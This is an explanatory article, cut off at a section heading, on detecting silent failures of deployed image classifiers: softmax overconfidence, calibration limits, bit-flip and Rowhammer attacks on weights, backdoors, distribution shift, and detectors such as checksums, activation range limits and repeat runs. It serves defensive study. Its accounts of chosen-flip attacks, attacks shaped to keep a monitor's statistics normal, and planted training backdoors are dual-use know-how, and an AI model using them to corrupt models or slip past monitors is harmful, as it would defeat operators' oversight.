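# Detecting corrupted models, distribution shift and adversarial inputs behind confident wrong predictions

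## How a deployed network can be wrong without any sign of error

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its builders train it on labelled examples, test it on others they held back, and then deploy it on inputs that nobody has labelled, so they can no longer measure its accuracy directly. Such classifiers sort medical scans, satellite images and the view from a car's camera. In each case the output is a class name with a percentage beside it, whether the answer is right or wrong.

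When ordinary software fails, it often crashes or shows an error message. Machine learning systems can fail without doing either. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* calls this "silent failure" and traces it to hardware faults, malicious manipulation and changes in the environment. To get a warning, engineers have to add a detector, or monitor, which flags suspect predictions while the network runs.

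### From an input to a percentage

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The input is the pair of numbers (0, 1). Each of the three neurons in the next layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, which are stored numbers fixed by training, then adds the results and a stored bias, which is zero here. The sums are 1, −2 and 1. The layer then applies a simple function to each sum. The common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so the layer outputs 1, 0 and 1. These outputs are called activations. The network computes them afresh for every input, while the weights stay the same. Repeating the step with the next block of weights gives sums of 3, −2 and 8, and activations of 3, 0 and 8.

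This procedure does not check where a number came from. If a memory fault had turned one stored 9 in that second block into a 90, the last sum would have been 89 instead of 8, and the calculation would have continued.

The final layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. To get a percentage, the network applies the softmax function, which turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

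p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The network's confidence is its largest softmax probability. For example, if three classes have logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.665.

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which is always positive, and divides it by the total so that the results sum to one. Any three finite logits therefore produce valid-looking probabilities, whether they come from a sound network given a clear photograph, a sound network given static, or a damaged network. Only an infinite or NaN (not a number) logit can break the formula, so a program that checks the output format will catch a few gross numerical failures and miss every other kind of error.

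The size of the percentage is not a much safer guide. Multiplying the same logits by ten, to (20, 10, 0), raises the confidence to 0.99995, even though the ranking of the classes is unchanged and there is no new evidence. Softmax depends exponentially on the gaps between logits, so the odds of the first class against the second rise from 2.7:1 to about 22,000:1. Anything that inflates the numbers inside the network can therefore push the confidence towards one.

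Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many high-confidence errors to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax function. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Wrong answers had an average confidence of 86% on real digits and 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

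### What calibration promises

A percentage would still be useful if it matched how often the answer is right. A classifier with this property is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. Formally, if Y is the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence, then perfect calibration means

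P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the second holds 400 with an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.03.

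Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were badly overconfident. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph set with 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.5%. They attribute this to training, which can still reduce the penalty score by raising the confidence once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. Their remedy, temperature scaling, reverses the times-ten example by dividing all logits by one number T, chosen on held-back labelled data. This changes the confidence but never the predicted class, and it reduced the network's ECE to 1.3%.

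This result is good but limited, because calibration is an average. A classifier that answers "cat, 70%" for every photograph is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the photographs show cats, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. The more important limit here is that calibration is defined for one particular function and one particular population of inputs. Guo and colleagues state that they assume training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. If the weights or the input population change after calibration is measured, the measurement no longer applies to the network in use. Even if neither changes, a calibrated confidence of 0.99 allows one error in a hundred random inputs that receive it, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that cause those errors.

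Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested changed inputs directly in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applying 80 distortions (16 types at 5 strengths) to CIFAR-10 and comparing seven ways of estimating uncertainty. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images and helped on distorted ones, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was still at least 0.18 on the worst quarter of the distorted sets, compared with at least 0.29 without correction. On online advertising data with some input categories scrambled, temperature scaling slightly raised the median ECE, from 0.097 to 0.113.

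The problem persists in newer and larger networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Fifteen were pretrained and left unchanged, and one was a baseline of random features. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each, then added synthetic cloud to satellite images in five grades. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third grade and 0.15 at the fifth, where cloud covers the whole scene. Accuracy is bound to fall under complete cloud, but confidence did not fall with it. For encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery, temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images did not reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) at the third grade, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Setting aside the least confident tenth of predictions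 normally raises accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened. Results may differ for real cloud or fully retrained encoders, but the direction agrees with what Ovadia and colleagues found seven years earlier.

Some networks are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that this was true of several recent image networks on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the test images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. Distorting the images raised confidence relative to accuracy, as it does in older networks, so mild distortions brought the two closer together. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 on familiar images. But under the strongest distortions, it left another of the networks, EVA, with an ECE 0.034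 higher than with no correction, probably because it had removed the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the distortions. Someone who calibrates on the test set cannot tell from it how large the calibration error will be on later data, and cannot always tell whether the correction will help.

None of these experiments damaged the weights. We can only argue that a damaged network is a different function from the one whose calibration was measured, so the measured calibration may not hold. This argument doesn't establish how misleading the damaged network's confidence will be.

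### Three things that can change

A deployed network computes a function f on inputs from a population P. The sources of failure differ in which part of this setup they change.

- **Model corruption** alters the function. The stored weights or the running computation have changed, so f is no longer the f that its builders tested. A bit flip, the change of one stored binary digit, is the basic case.
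- **Distribution shift** alters the population. The network is intact, but the inputs now come from somewhere other than the training data did. Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations*, separate covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the old labels still apply (fog, a new camera, another region), from semantic shift, where new classes turn up. A single input from a foreign distribution is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.
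- **An adversarial input** is an alteration of one chosen input x. The attacker looks for a disturbance δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) differs from the true label. The limit usually serves to keep the change hard to notice.

Sorting these failures by intent would separate accidents from attacks even when they have the same source. Bits in memory can flip by accident, for example, but an attacker can also flip them on purpose. A scratched lens is a hardware fault, but it belongs under distribution shift because it changes every picture that reaches the network without changing the network itself.

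| Source | Usual cause | Intent | Persistence | Proper response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model corruption | Faults in memory or processor; tampering | Mostly none, sometimes hostile | Lasting if a stored weight has changed; one inference if only an activation has | Restore the weights |
| Distribution shift | New places, seasons, sensors or classes | None | Mostly lasting; a lone odd input passes | Retrain, or defer to a person |
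| Adversarial input | A disturbance computed to cause an error | Hostile | One inference, unless the attacker repeats it | Reject the input |

In the persistence column, a persistent cause affects many successive inferences (an inference is one run of the network on one input), and a transient cause affects only one. *Robust AI* uses the standard hardware engineering terms, in which a transient fault is a temporary disturbance and a permanent fault is lasting damage to a component. A soft error, which is a bit flip that leaves the hardware undamaged, is a transient fault in that sense. But if it hits a stored weight, every later inference uses the wrong value until somebody rewrites it, so the cause is persistent in the sense that matters for monitoring.

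Telling the sources apart matters because they need different responses, as the column on responses shows. Reloading clean weights does not help a camera in fog. If a memory chip is failing, retraining the network or restoring its weights puts them back into the same bad cells, so someone has to replace the chip. An operator who mistakes an attack for a distribution shift and adds the strange inputs to the next training set lets the attacker influence the training.

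### Anomalies, errors and causes

Researchers often say that a detector catches the failures of a deployed network, but this can refer to at least three different tasks. A detector may flag an unusual input or computation, recognize that a prediction is wrong, or identify the source of the problem, which is called attribution. Success at one of these tasks is only weak evidence of success at the others.

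*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears to show how anomalies differ from errors. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is an outlier by any reasonable definition, but if the classifier answers "ape", a detector that withholds the answer discards a correct prediction. If the classifier labels an ordinary bear, much like those in training, as an ape, it makes an error on an input that is not an outlier. A picture of a meerkat is an outlier and also produces an error, because neither available answer can be right.

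They object that researchers mostly evaluate OOD detection methods on how well they detect outliers, but promote them as ways to catch wrong predictions. The usual evaluation even rewards a detector for accepting the misclassified bear, because the image came from the training distribution. When they tested methods from several fields on how well they caught wrong predictions under many kinds of shift, plain softmax confidence performed best overall. This is consistent with the cloud experiment, since a score can outperform the others on average and still fail under severe cloud.

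Damaged weights also do not always cause errors. A bit flip may change a weight so slightly that every prediction stays correct, so an integrity check can correctly detect the flip without showing whether any prediction is wrong. Many errors also occur without a corrupted model, distribution shift or adversarial input. The CIFAR-10 network that Hendrycks and Gimpel used was wrong on about 5% of ordinary test images, even though its weights were intact and nobody was attacking it.

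Attribution is even harder, because the same unusual activation might come from a flipped bit, a foggy image or a crafted one. Sayyed and colleagues describe work on adversarial inputs and work on OOD inputs as separate domains that lack a unified view. Their own attempt to join the two covers only disturbances of the input, and faults in the weights are studied in a separate literature. A detector from one of these fields may well not have been tested against the sources that the others study.

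### Counting the alarms

Most detectors produce a score and flag an inference when its score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. The detection rate (also called the true-positive rate, or recall) is the share of abnormal cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal inferences that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative on its own.

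To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when a classifier assigns high confidence to abnormal inputs. For example, the digit classifier assigned 91% confidence to random noise, but Hendrycks and Gimpel separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because most real digits received even higher confidence.

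The AUROC does not depend on how rare the abnormal cases are, and in a deployed system they are usually very rare. Suppose that 1 inference in 1,000 is faulty, and that a detector catches 80% of the faulty ones with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million inferences, the detector flags 800 of the 1,000 faulty ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 normal ones. An operator who investigates all 10,790 alarms will find a fault in only about 7% of them.

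A camera system that runs 30 inferences a second makes 108,000 an hour, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 1,080 false alarms an hour. If the faults and the detection rate stayed the same, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be right, and there would still be about 86 false alarms an hour.

The effect shows up in real measurements too. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used softmax confidence to find misclassified digits, the AUROC was a nearly perfect 0.97. But with errors as the class to detect, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.48. This curve plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of errors detected, so it takes the rarity of errors into account. Under 2% of the digits were misclassified, so false alarms on even a small fraction of the others were enough to outnumber the errors detected. A random detector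 would have scored 0.017, so softmax confidence was still very informative, though much less so than 0.97 suggests.

If a fault lasts, the monitor can wait for several flags in a row before acting. With the detector above, if false flags were independent, the probability of three consecutive false ones would be one in a million, or about one occurrence every nine hours at 30 inferences a second. A lasting fault would trigger all three flags about half the time, and the monitor would soon have another chance to detect it if they didn't all trigger. Independence is an optimistic assumption for video, where one confusing frame tends to follow another. Waiting also doesn't help when the cause affects only a single inference, as with a transient computation error or one crafted image, because it is gone by the next frame.

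## Corrupted weights and how they are caught

A bit flip in a stored weight can leave every answer unchanged, or it can make the network assign the same wrong class to nearly every input with full confidence. The effect depends mostly on the bit's position and the number format.

### One bit in one weight

Developers commonly store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign s, eight bits give an exponent E, and 23 bits give the mantissa M, which holds the digits after the leading 1. Reading E and M as whole numbers, the value is

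(−1)^s × (1 + M / 2^23) × 2^(E − 127)

The formula applies to exponents from 1 to 254. An exponent of 0 represents zero and extremely small numbers, and 255 represents infinity and NaN.

For a weight of 0.5, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and M is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit turns E into 254, so the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8.

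| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |

Only one of these six flips produces an enormous number. Any weight smaller than 1 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, and flipping that bit multiplies the weight by 2^128, unless the weight is zero or close to it. The next few exponent bits are usually 1 already, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight almost to zero, which removes one small contribution among many.

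Many deployed networks instead store their weights as 8-bit integers, which take less memory and make the network run faster. This conversion is called quantization. In the usual encoding, two's complement, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 3 is 00000011, and flipping its top bit gives −128 + 3 = −125. No single flip can change the integer by more than 128. Multiplying the integer by its layer's step size gives the weight. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.5, the step is 0.5/127, and the flip moves the weight from about 0.012 to −0.49. This is a large error, but the layer may well contain other weights of that size.

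### From a huge weight to a confident answer

Suppose the weight of 1.7 × 10^38 is in the second-to-last layer and is multiplied by an activation of 1. The neuron's other inputs add only a few units, which are lost to rounding. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the neuron outputs 1.7 × 10^38. If the final layer multiplies this by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for three classes, the logits are about 3.4 × 10^37, 1.7 × 10^37 and −5.1 × 10^37, and the other neurons' contributions are also lost to rounding.

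Softmax software normally subtracts the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials, which prevents overflow without changing the probabilities. The first class then gets exp(0), which is 1, and the other two get the exponential of an enormous negative number, which the computer rounds to 0, so the confidence is exactly 1. The winning class depends only on the weights leading out of the damaged neuron, so the network gives the same answer for every image that activates the damaged connection.

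Sometimes the calculation produces infinity or NaN instead of a finite number. The largest finite number in this format is about 3.4 × 10^38. An activation of 4 instead of 1 would have pushed the product past that limit, and the computer would have recorded infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity, or multiplying it by zero, gives NaN, and any later sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. A program can detect NaN with a one-line check. A bit flip can also turn a weight directly into NaN. For example, a weight of 1.5 has an exponent of 127, or 01111111, and flipping the top bit changes it to the special code 255.

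Trained weights are usually smaller than 1, so a single bit flip usually can't turn one directly into infinity or NaN. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) put the chance that one flipped bit leads to either value at under 1% in the three image classifiers they tested. A check for NaN therefore misses most of the flips that change answers.

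### How many bits matter

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured how common the dangerous bits are. They flipped bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers and tested the accuracy after each flip. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could make the network lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. For eight small digit classifiers, they tried every bit of every weight. Doing the same for the largest network would have taken about 942 days, so for the five ImageNet classifiers they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the top exponent bit.

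In nearly all the networks, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Most had at least one weight where a single bit flip removed over 90% of the accuracy. In the five networks where the researchers compared flip directions, every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1. The vulnerable share is close to half because ReLU blocks the damage from most negative weights by replacing the resulting huge negative sums with zero. When the researchers replaced ReLU with a variant that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share in one digit classifier rose from 50% to 99%.

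These shares describe the worst bit in each weight, but an accidental flip can hit any bit at random. Hong and colleagues estimate that a random flip in the ImageNet network VGG16 has at least a 1.3% chance of serious harm, which is the 42.1% vulnerable share divided by 32 bits. Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, put 4,160 faults into randomly chosen weight bits of ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier. About 2.2% of the inferences on the damaged networks gave a different answer from the sound network, and faults in the top exponent bit caused 98.6% of those changes. The two studies count slightly different things, but both suggest that an accidental flip usually has no visible effect.

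An attacker can do more damage than chance errors by using Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips that lets one program disturb bits belonging to another. Hong and colleagues simulated it on VGG16 using measurements from 12 memory modules. Even an attacker with no control over which bits flipped caused serious damage in an average of 15.6 out of 25 attempts, because each attempt could flip many bits. Only 6 of the 300 attempts crashed the program, so an operator relying on crashes to detect the attack would have missed nearly all the attempts.

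Quantization can make a network less vulnerable to bit flips, but a few well-chosen flips can still ruin it. In one digit classifier, Hong and colleagues found that converting the weights to 8-bit integers reduced the vulnerable share from 49% to zero. In the same year, Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, attacked an 8-bit version of ResNet-18 that classified 69.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Over five trials, a median of 13 flips among about 93 million bits reduced its accuracy to below 0.2%, when guessing among the thousand classes would give 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits in the same network lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

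The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in a small network, while Rakin and colleagues looked for a combination of flips in a much larger one. Their attacker also needs full knowledge of the weights, which is easy to get for a public model but hard for a private one. Larger size did not protect ResNet-50, which failed after 11 flips. The position of the flips mattered more. In a CIFAR-10 version of VGG16, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. Rakin and colleagues suggest that an early error grows as later layers multiply it, but they add that this explanation may be too simple for other designs.

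Serious damage doesn't require an extreme weight either. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, reversed the signs of chosen weights in a CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18. Accuracy fell from 93.1% to 41.7% after 50 flips and to 29.3% after 100. A sign flip leaves the size of a weight unchanged, and Hong and colleagues had found single sign flips harmless, so the harm came from many moderate errors adding up. *BARE-AI* also covers language models, which are discussed in their own section below.

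Accidental faults remain a concern in small devices. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, list low operating voltages, heat and ageing among the causes, and note that such devices often lack the power budget for hardware protection. Their method limits the damage from faults but does not alert anyone to it. They measured how sensitive each layer was to random bit flips and used the results to decide which processor should run it. Under a mix of random faults, accuracy was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than with a placement chosen only for speed and energy.

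### Checking the weights themselves

The simplest way to find a changed weight is to compare the weights with a record made before deployment. A checksum does this with addition. For example, a group of four 8-bit weights, 3, 14, −7 and 22, adds up to 32. The operator stores this sum and has the device repeat the addition whenever it uses the group. If the 3 changes to −125, the sum becomes −96 and the check fails.

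*RADAR* (2021) describes a checksum scheme against chosen-flip attacks like the one above. The check runs during inference because attacks at run time can get past a check that runs only periodically. In simulation, the scheme added less than 1% to inference time. Ten flips had reduced one model's accuracy to below 1%, and the scheme's repair step brought it back above 69%.

A plain sum misses errors that cancel out. If the sign bit of −7 flips as well, it becomes 121, and the new weights −125, 14, 121 and 22 still add up to 32. A cryptographic hash catches such changes. It turns the weights into a short code, and nobody can in practice find a different set of weights with the same code, but it takes more computation than a sum.

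Some memory has a similar check built in, an error-correcting code that stores extra bits beside the data. A common version adds 8 bits to every 64, which lets it correct one flipped bit in the block and detect two. Geissler and colleagues note that designers often protect only selected parts of memory because of the cost, and that these codes typically cannot correct several flips at once. Rakin and colleagues cite research in which Rowhammer attacks got past such codes.

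All these checks cover only stored data, so they miss errors in the processor's arithmetic or in an activation. They also don't measure harm. By the estimates above, most accidental flips that trigger an alarm will have changed no prediction. Alarms for harmless flips hardly matter to an operator who can reload the weights in a second, but they matter more if every alarm stops a vehicle.

### Watching the activations

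Range limits look for the consequences of a damaged weight instead. Before deployment, the developer runs a large set of images through the sound network and records the smallest and largest activation in each layer. During use, a monitor flags any activation outside these limits. Ranger, an earlier method that Geissler and colleagues built on, also pulls the value back to the nearest limit:

r(x) = T_up if x > T_up; T_low if x < T_low; x otherwise

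where T_up and T_low are the recorded limits. In ResNet-50 the upper limits lay between 1 and 45, depending on the layer, so an activation of 10^38 is easy to spot. If the limit is 45, Ranger continues with 45. A variant called clipping continues with zero.

Geissler and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers by damaging one weight at a time, in 500 different ways, and running 1,000 images through each damaged network. Precision (the share of alarms that coincided with a wrong answer) and recall (the share of wrong answers that raised an alarm) were both above 99%, because nearly all the harmful flips were in the top exponent bit and produced activations far outside any normal range. When the researchers damaged activations instead of weights, the limits still caught almost every wrong answer, but more of the alarms occurred when the answer was still correct.

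8-bit networks have no such extreme values to find. In *DeepDyve*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) set limits 10% beyond the normal range in four quantized classifiers and flipped random bits. The limits caught between 3% and 13% of the faults that changed an answer. Such limits may also miss the sign flips from 2026 in floating-point networks, because weights of ordinary size needn't produce activations outside the normal range.

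Rahaman and colleagues propose hardware counters that record more than the extremes of each layer's activations. The counters sit inside the chip that runs the network and record the share of activations close to zero, their spread, the weight of their tails, and their similarity to a stored profile of the sound network. A small classifier, trained on examples from sound and damaged networks, then classifies the current statistics as sound or damaged. Security engineers have long used processor counters to find malicious software, but those count general processor events, which reflect the network only indirectly.

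Detection accuracy was 95–98% for exponent flips, 90–93% for sign flips and 70–75% for mantissa flips. In 8-bit image classifiers it stayed above 95%. When Rahaman and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, with flips designed to keep the statistics normal, accuracy was still at least 93.8%. To protect the monitor itself from attack, they keep its few kilobytes of data on the chip, where Rowhammer cannot reach them. They estimate that the monitor increases energy use by under 3% and inference time by about 10%.

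There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. The accuracies come from a software imitation of the counters on a graphics processor, and only the overhead estimates come from a chip design. The reported accuracy of 91.3% for a single random flip is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Since 23 of the 32 bits in a floating-point weight are mantissa bits, the rates for the three groups would average about 79% if the flips were spread evenly. The random flips may have favoured the high bits, or the two tests may have differed in some other way. The ranking of useful statistics also includes the loss, a measure of error that normally requires the correct label, which a deployed network doesn't have.

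False alarms would also be a problem in practice. In the single-flip test, the monitor raised a false alarm in 4.2% of the cases without a flip. At 30 inferences a second, that is about 4,500 false alarms an hour, so the monitor would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

Unusual activation statistics don't identify the cause either, since fog or a crafted image can also produce them. A later section describes an attempt to separate these causes using activation quantiles.

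### Running the network again

A more direct test is to repeat the computation. Doing so for every input doubles the amount of computation, so Li and colleagues run a much smaller network beside the main one. If both predict the same class, the system accepts the answer. If their predictions differ, it runs the main network again and accepts the second result, even if that still differs from the small network's prediction.

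The extra computation, as a share of the main network's, is

c + (1 − a)

where c is the relative cost of the small network and a is the share of inputs on which the two agree when nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues compare three hypothetical checkers. One costs 1% and agrees on 80% of inputs, which adds 21% in total because of all the unnecessary repeats. A checker that costs 5% and agrees on 92% adds only 13%. Going up to a cost of 10% for 94% agreement brings the total back to 16%.

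They tested the method and the range limits on the same 8-bit networks. The table shows what share of the faults that changed an answer each one caught, for random bit flips and for flips chosen with Rakin and colleagues' method.

| Data set | Range limits, random flips | Range limits, chosen flips | DeepDyve, random flips | DeepDyve, chosen flips | Extra computation for DeepDyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
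| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 44.5% | 75.9% | 97.9% | 9.1% |
| Traffic signs | 3.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 99.0% | 80.8% | 99.6% | 27.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.7% | over 99.9% | 83.0% | over 99.9% | 36.8% |

The small network is better in every row, but its overhead rises steeply on tasks it does poorly. Under attack, range limits catch nearly everything on two data sets and almost nothing on traffic signs. Testing them only on CIFAR-100 would make them seem far more reliable than they are.

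DeepDyve's recovery step relies on the explicit assumption that the same fault will not occur in two consecutive runs. Li and colleagues argue that a Rowhammer attack takes minutes to prepare, so an attacker would not have time to repeat it before the second run. The assumption seems to me to hold only for faults that vanish on their own. A weight that has flipped in memory is still wrong in the second run, with no further action by the attacker. The small network may detect the error, but the second run will produce the same wrong answer and the system will accept it. To recover, the system would have to reload the weights from a clean copy before the second run.

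A repeat run helps identify the cause of an error for the same reason that it is limited as a repair. A sound network is a fixed function, so it gives the same answer for the same image every time, even if the image is unusual or adversarial. If the answer changes, one of the two runs must have had a transient fault. If it stays the same, a transient fault is very unlikely, and the remaining possible causes are lasting damage and the input itself. Both runs should use the same hardware and settings, since Geissler and colleagues saw small numerical differences between processors and between batch sizes even when the faults were the same.

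### Test images with recorded answers

An operator can distinguish lasting damage from a bad input by testing the network on stored images instead of live ones. Before deployment, the operator records the undamaged network's answers to a few images, then reruns those images from time to time. The recorded answers don't have to be correct, because the test only checks whether the network still gives the same ones. Fog in front of the camera cannot affect a stored image, and neither can an attacker who alters only live inputs. A repeatable mismatch therefore means that the network or its hardware has changed.

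The choice of images matters because most faults leave most answers unchanged. Turco and colleagues put thousands of faults into their network and recorded which images' answers each fault changed. They picked the image that revealed the most faults, then kept adding the one that revealed the most remaining faults until about 21 images covered them all. This set revealed 92.5% of the 645 faults that were harmful on images held back from the selection.

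Turco and colleagues use these tests as a second stage. The first stage adds up the activations after each layer and flags an inference if the sum is more than six standard deviations above its normal mean. It caught 98.6% of the wrong answers, as expected in a floating-point network where faults in the top exponent bit cause nearly all of them. The remaining faults changed an answer only when the two largest logits were close, so the system runs the stored images when the gap between them is small. Together the two stages caught 99.67% of the wrong answers. This is an excellent result, but it comes from one small network with floating-point weights and lasting faults. The first stage was also evaluated only on damaged networks, so the reported figures do not include a false-positive rate for an undamaged one.

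The trigger may also add a lot of computation. About 5.5% of ordinary images had a gap small enough to set it off. If each of these led the device to run all 21 test images, it would run about 1.2 extra inferences for every ordinary one. A timer would need much less computation to catch lasting damage. At 30 inferences a second, running the 21 images once a minute adds about 1.2% to the work, but a damaged network could go unnoticed for up to a minute.

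A corrupted network can still pass the test, because some harmful faults affect none of the stored images. An attacker may choose a bit flip for that reason. Hong and colleagues found single bit flips that made a network assign one particular image to a chosen wrong class while reducing its accuracy by less than 5%. A test with 21 other images could easily miss such a change, but a hash of the weights would catch it.

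### Combining the tests to find a cause

The repeat run, the hash and the stored images detect different problems, so their combined results narrow down the cause of a suspicious answer. The table applies when each test works as intended and the repeat run uses the same processor and the same weights in memory.

| Cause | Repeat of the same input | Hash of the weights | Stored test images |
|---|---|---|---|
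| Transient computation fault | Answer changes | Matches | Pass |
| Changed weight in memory | Same answer | Does not match | Fail, if one of them is sensitive to the change |
| Permanent processor defect | Usually the same answer | Matches | Fail, if one of them is sensitive to the defect |
| Unfamiliar or adversarial input | Same answer | Matches | Pass |
| Backdoor from training | Same answer | Matches | Pass |

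The faults in the second and third rows need different repairs. Reloading the weights helps if a weight has changed, but a defective processor will keep making errors even with correct weights. If the stored images fail while the hash matches, the processor is the more likely cause.

The last two rows have the same results. A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody plants during training, for example by adding doctored pictures to the training data. The network works normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as a small sticker, and then gives the class that the attacker chose. It passes every integrity check because the backdoor was already in the weights when the developer computed the hash and recorded the answers, and the weights haven't changed since. A hash would expose the backdoor only if somebody had swapped in the altered weights afterwards.

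## Unfamiliar inputs and why confidence misses them

A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of a frog "cat" or "dog" because it has no other classes. This happens even if the weights match their hash and the network passes its tests on stored images. The two softmax probabilities sum to one, so the larger is at least 50%. Both are conditional probabilities. The one for "cat" estimates how likely the picture is to show a cat if it shows either a cat or a dog, and no step in the calculation checks that condition.

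An extra class for "neither" would need training pictures of everything that is neither a cat nor a dog. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) considers this intractable because the number of such pictures is unlimited. Most detectors therefore leave the network as it is and compute a score from its outputs.

The obvious score to use is the network's confidence, which is sometimes near 50% for the frog. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that confidence almost always approaches 100% when inputs move far enough from the training data.

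### Why confidence rises far from the training data

The proof covers networks built from ReLU and the usual kinds of layers. As long as the same neurons are switched off, meaning that their ReLU outputs zero, the rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

V and a change when a neuron switches on or off, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a. These regions are convex, meaning a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

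Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray that starts at zero. Once the ray leaves a region, it can't come back, because the region is convex and would have to contain the whole stretch in between. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the row of V for that class. This is a straight line in α with slope v_k · x. If no two rows of V are identical, then for almost every x one class has the steepest slope, and its lead over every other class grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the confidence in that class tends to one.

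For example, suppose we change only the scale of an input, multiplying it by α, and two classes have logits 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 3 for α ≥ 1. At α = 1, the second class leads with a confidence of 0.82, and at α = 4 the two are tied. At α = 10, the logits are 21 and 18, so the first class has a confidence of 0.95, which rises to 0.9997 at α = 20.

Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the logits by T makes the slopes shallower but the gap still grows without limit. The condition about identical rows is easy to meet. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that wouldn't meet it, unless its output is constant.

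The behaviour comes from the architecture, and some other classifiers don't have it. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. When an input is far from all the training examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

### Inputs closer to the training data

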